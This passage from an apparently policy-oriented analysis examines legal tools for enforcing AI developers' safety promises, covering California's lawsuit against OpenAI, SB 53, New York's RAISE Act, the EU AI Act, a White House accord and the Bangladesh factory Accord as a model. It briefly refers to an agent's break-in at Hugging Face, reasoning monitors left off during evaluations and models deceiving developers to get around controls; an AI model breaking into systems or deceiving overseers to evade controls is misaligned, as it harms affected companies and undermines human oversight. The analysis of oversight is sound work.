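There is concrete evidence for the first claim. OpenAI has admitted that its automated monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the July evaluations, and a court can compare that with what the company had said about monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" expresses an opinion, or that the company's statements concerned released models and ordinary internal use, so the exact wording and dates of the statements will matter.

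The second claim, public nuisance, is less predictable. In a California case that began in 2000, local governments used it to sue companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Other courts have resisted applying it to products and businesses. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance verdict against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company is for that company to sue over. The state would probably reply by pointing to the number of incidents and to how many people use systems that an agent could attack.

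#### The agreements and the committee

The lawsuit does not appear to rely on the restructuring agreements. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provisions of the Civil Code. Its introduction mentions neither the memorandum nor the Safety and Security Committee, and press accounts describe only those two claims. The memorandum preserved Bonta's right to bring other cases, so he did not need to show that OpenAI had broken it.

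Suing under consumer law rather than the agreements probably makes the state's case easier. The state can compare public statements with what staff did, whereas a suit under the agreements might have required it to establish what "safety and security" covers and what the directors were thinking. However, winning under consumer law would not settle whether the committee must approve the testing of dangerous models.

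The committee could still become important to the case because its parent nonprofit is a defendant. California can ask for documents showing what the committee knew before July and what it did afterwards. This would be the first chance for an outsider with legal powers to find out whether anyone told the committee's members about the warnings. The answer might remain secret if the parties settle early or the judge seals the records. If the state wins penalties from the nonprofit, some of the money could come from funds meant for charity.

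#### Other enforcers

Other authorities have also started to examine OpenAI's promises. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states had jointly demanded information about the July incident. On 14 October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These cases concern harm to users of a released product and show that states are applying consumer law to AI without waiting for Congress.

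The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a similar national ban on deceptive practices, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic the same day, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Bonta said at a conference that he is also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

### How SB 53 enforces a developer's own words

Consumer law penalizes companies that mislead people about what they do. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to keep their written safety commitments. Its main rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach.

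Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover topics listed in the law, including how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects model weights, and manages danger from models it uses internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

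Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. If a developer would lose $50 million (an invented figure) by delaying a release for a week, a single maximum fine would not deter it, even if it were certain of being caught. The penalty could matter more if a court counted many violations, or if customers and investors reacted to the finding.

#### Why vague wording is safer

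A developer that makes a better safety promise can face a larger fine than another that takes the same risk. Suppose one developer promises to "run automated monitors on every cyber evaluation", another promises to monitor evaluations "as appropriate", and both leave their monitors off for ten tests. The first has broken its framework, perhaps ten times, and could owe up to $10 million. The second may owe nothing, because it can argue that monitoring was not appropriate for those tests.

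Developers must cover the topics the law lists, which limits how little they can say, but the law does not specify how strict a threshold must be or how many tests a company must run. Its ban on misleading statements helps only when a vague promise gives a false impression. Companies may still write precise commitments to attract customers and staff, or because their own researchers insist on them, but the law gives them a reason to write fewer. OpenAI's narrower framework, published in May 2026 partly to comply with SB 53, fits that incentive but does not prove that it was the motive.

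Legislators could set minimum commitments, which would remove much of a developer's incentive to promise less in order to reduce its legal exposure. But a specific test written into a statute may be out of date within a year, and the legislature would have to act again to change it.

#### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project made the first public accusation of a breach about five weeks after the law took effect. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without a protection that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI read the requirement more narrowly.

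A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and nobody has yet asked one to. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, and Attorney General Bonta is not known to have brought a case over the model. He may have agreed with OpenAI's reading, thought a dispute over ambiguous wording was a poor first test of the law, or had other priorities. He does not have to give reasons, so the public cannot tell whether he rejected an allegation or never examined it. By contrast, people whose Section 2.206 petitions are refused by the nuclear regulator receive the refusal in writing.

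#### Reports, whistleblowers and missing audits

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. An incident without injuries can qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might reasonably have argued in July that the law did not require a report.

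The law protects employees who assess these risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients. An OpenAI researcher who reported a breach to METR would therefore have less protection than one who reported it to the attorney general, even though METR might understand the problem sooner.

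An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking for a stronger law with independent audits and shutdown controls. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the company's own reforms remained voluntary. OpenAI had a respectable reason to want a law, which would impose the same costs on its rivals, but that does not explain why it could not accept an auditor with full access in the meantime.

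### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register with the state from November 2026. Like SB 53, the final version requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration gives officials a list of the companies they oversee and a contact at each, but it does not show whether a company's safeguards work.

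The European Union relies less on the developer's own wording. Its AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models pose the greatest risks must test and secure them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show compliance some other way.

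The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the provider to take safety measures. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the largest single fine SB 53 allows.

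A vague framework also protects a company less in Europe, because the law requires it to reduce risk whatever the framework says. But the law leaves much room for argument about how much reduction is enough, and the AI Office must judge this with far fewer specialists than the developers have. The code calls for outside evaluators to examine the riskiest models but allows exceptions, for example when a company cannot find a qualified one. The Commission had not announced a fine against a major developer under these powers by the time OpenAI began its November pilots, though three months would have been very quick for such a case.

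### The White House Accord and Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It calls for each company to maintain internal controls, have an external auditor check them, and assign a board committee to oversee them. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary, and it gives nobody the right to sue or fine a company that ignores it.

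The accord combines two arrangements that companies had already tried. OpenAI had a board committee that could stop a release, and Anthropic had a safety and risk committee. The accord does not require a committee to have the power to stop a release. An "external auditor" could likewise mean a team with access to internal records or a firm that reviews a summary, and the company chooses and pays it. Financial auditing is different because the law requires public companies to hire an auditor, others write the accounting standards, and an American regulator inspects the auditors.

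Since then, OpenAI has cited the accord when announcing its four outside assessments. Anthropic gave METR far wider access in October, though it had already promised to admit embedded evaluators before signing the accord. No comparable programme at Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI is known to have followed from the accord. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton can press the companies privately, and a government that buys AI and controls chip exports has ways to put pressure on them. But this pressure depends on the president's priorities, and outsiders would not know when he had used it.

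The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, a state attorney general could treat the claim as deceptive. A company that joined the accord and did little, but made no such claim, would be much harder to sue.

Reuters reported in mid-November that some members of Congress had proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. It had not become law. Any audit bill would have to settle who pays the auditors, whether they can publish their findings, and whether a failed audit stops a release. Congress could also override state laws in the same bill, which might leave developers with weaker duties overall if the federal audit were narrow.

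The table compares the rules that apply to AI developers.

| Rule | In force | Whose standard applies | Who can act on a breach | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | October 2025 | Terms OpenAI negotiated with two states | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | A court order; no fixed fine |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Long before AI | What the public would understand from the company's statements | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money | Court orders; up to $2,500 per violation in public cases |
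| SB 53 | January 2026 | Largely the developer's own framework | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Largely the developer's own framework | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | The law, with the code as a guide | The European Commission | Up to 3% of revenue; restriction or withdrawal of a model |
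| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | General terms the companies accepted | Nobody | None in law |

### What the Bangladesh factory Accord adds

In every row of that table, either public officials are mainly responsible for enforcement or there is none. Clothing companies tried a different approach after the Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, on 24 April 2013. The collapse killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Several factories in the building had passed inspections commissioned by Western brands, but those inspections covered working conditions, not whether the building was sound.

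Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. The brands had to require their suppliers to make repairs, help ensure the suppliers could afford them, and stop buying from those that refused. A steering committee oversaw the work, with equal seats for brands and unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

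The unions could also enforce these promises. Complaints went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, in which private judges hear the case and courts in the company's home country can enforce their decision. The people at risk were represented by unions that had a contract, money for lawyers and a strong reason to use both. California's residents had no such rights in *Martinez*, and neither do people who might be harmed by an unsafe AI model.

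In 2016 two international union federations brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers fix hazards on time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases, and in 2017 the arbitrators rejected the brands' argument that the cases should not be heard. Both brands then settled before a final decision, which suggests that a credible threat of losing was enough. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

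The results were better than voluntary inspections had produced. Engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories in the first five years, and by 2018 suppliers had fixed about 85% of the hazards found. The Bangladeshi government, a rival group of brands and worldwide attention also pushed factories to improve, so the contract does not explain all of the progress. Fire doors and cracked columns are also easier to inspect than an AI model's tendency to deceive its users.

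The arrangement had several limits. The settlements kept the brands' names secret, so customers could not respond. The cases took about two years, while workers kept working in unsafe buildings. Factory owners had not signed the Accord, and many resented foreign inspectors. After a legal fight in Bangladesh's courts, a new body that includes the owners took over the inspections in 2020. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies stayed out from the start and set up their own programme, which gave unions no comparable right to take a brand to arbitration. A binding agreement can lower G by making rivals bear the same costs, but only among those who sign it.

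AI developers could copy the central feature of the clothing brands' agreement with the unions by signing a common contract with an organisation that represents people outside the industry. The organisation could then take them to arbitration over a missed test or an unreported incident, and arbitrators could hear trade secrets in private. The unions had members in the factories who could tell them when a promised repair had not happened. An organisation enforcing an AI contract would need evaluators or employees who were free to speak. The AI companies would also have to agree to the contract. The clothing brands agreed to theirs within weeks of a disaster, after newspapers had published photographs of their labels in the rubble.
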